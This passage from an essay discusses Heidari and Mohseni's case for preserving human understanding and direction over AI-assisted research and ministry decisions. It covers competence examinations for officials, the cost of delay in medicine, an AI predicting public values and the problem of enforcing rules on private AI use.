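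New officials would make their own forecasts until senior colleagues judged them competent. Heidari and Mohseni prefer requiring competence to requiring a fixed number of repetitions, and would let people rely on AI more as they improve. Experienced officials could defend last winter's forecast aloud and make a new one from raw figures in front of colleagues, the kind of examination that Heidari and Mohseni recommend for doctoral students. If 40 officials each spent three days a year on this, that would total 120 working days, a little over half of one person's working year.

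A ministry is in one way a harder case than mathematics, because officials have no proof checker for an AI's recommendations. Mathematicians know that a checked proof is correct before they try to understand it, but officials often have to decide whether to trust a recommendation at the same time as they decide whether they understand it.

### When delay costs lives

If AI alone could find a cure years sooner, insisting on human-led research would lead to avoidable deaths. Heidari and Mohseni reply that doctors can use a treatment as soon as trials show that it works, while researchers keep trying to explain it. Unlike a limit on the accuracy of AI advice, their rules let patients get the best treatment available, and they include an exception for extreme urgency. Heidari and Mohseni add that people are less able to foresee and correct the consequences of using something nobody understands,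 and that in the extreme, human survival depends on being able to rebuild or replace the systems people rely on.

This removes most of the delay in using a discovery but not the delay in making the next one, as Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge. Suppose 100 scientists working with AI could find ten treatments a year, and 20 of them moved to explaining treatments that already work. If discoveries fell in proportion, the rest would find eight a year, and some patients would die without the other two. Heidari and Mohseni think understanding is valuable enough to justify this loss, but they do not say how large a loss would be too much. Their point about survival is a good reason to keep enough experts to rebuild essential systems, but a weaker reason to explain every drug.

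The reply is also weaker in government because it depends on trials, which are rarely possible for a one-off decision. If an AI system recommends closing a power station for reasons nobody can follow, the minister may have to choose between acting on advice nobody has verified and waiting, accepting any harm the delay causes.

### An AI that knows what people want

A perfect AI might identify people's values more accurately than they can. Suppose it correctly predicts that, after a full public debate, citizens would accept a slightly higher risk of power cuts in return for lower bills. Holding the debate might then seem pointless.

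Heidari and Mohseni compare this to an election. Even if an AI could predict the result with certainty, announcing the winner would not replace the vote, because the winner's authority comes from citizens deliberating and voting. They also argue that people form their values partly by discussing them, so there may be no settled answer for an AI to discover beforehand. They welcome AI systems that gather people's preferences and make proposals, but people would still set the standards for judging a proposal, adopt it for reasons they could state, and reject it openly if they disagreed.

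The election analogy is persuasive where there would otherwise be an election, but no public vote decides how much risk of a power cut is acceptable. A few officials may decide that in a meeting, and the AI's prediction could be much closer to what citizens want than the officials' guess. Heidari and Mohseni accept that scientists and funders choose most research questions with little public input, and reply that those deliberations should become more inclusive. That is a good aim, but if nobody will organise the debate this year, the ministry has to choose between the prediction and the guess. It could publish the prediction with its reasons for accepting or rejecting it, and let citizens object.

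That compromise would not satisfy everyone. A household that loses heating because voters chose a worse policy may care more about the heating than about who chose the policy. Heidari and Mohseni give weight to self-government even when people govern less well, and improving AI cannot settle whether that weight is right.

### Rules that nobody can enforce

No one can see whether a researcher asked an AI system before forming an opinion. Rules against private use therefore penalise honest people, who give up a better tool while others secretly keep using it. Some of Shen and Tamkin's participants secretly kept using AI in this way.

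Heidari and Mohseni largely agree, so they rely on what others can check. An examiner can test whether someone can defend their work without AI, however they produced it. If researchers claim in a paper that they understand a result, a colleague can ask them to explain it. Heidari and Mohseni limit rules about how people work to settings where others can watch, such as courses and supervised training, and treat the rest as advice. Someone who used AI in private to learn the subject properly would and should pass the examination.

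Examiners have to understand the subject too. If a ministry's senior officials lost their skills first, they could pass juniors who gave fluent but mistaken answers, and each group of examiners might be weaker than the last. Examiners from universities or other governments would help, as long as they had not all learned from the same AI system.

Direction is harder to check than understanding. A ministry can put an official's name on every forecast, but an official who approves all 200 may have read each one carefully or none at all. Counting rejections would only encourage officials to reject a few at random. Supervisors could add some deliberately flawed forecasts and see whether the official stopped them, which would at least show whether the official was reading them.

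Universities and journals have less influence over companies, which can publish and announce results without their approval. Heidari and Mohseni admit that scientists cannot preserve human understanding and direction on their own by following the recommendations. They suggest that funders support publicly governed or open AI models, so that science does not depend on a few companies' choices. NPR reports that when OpenAI announced its outside advisers on mathematics in September, it told them they would have no say in how fast it pursued new results.
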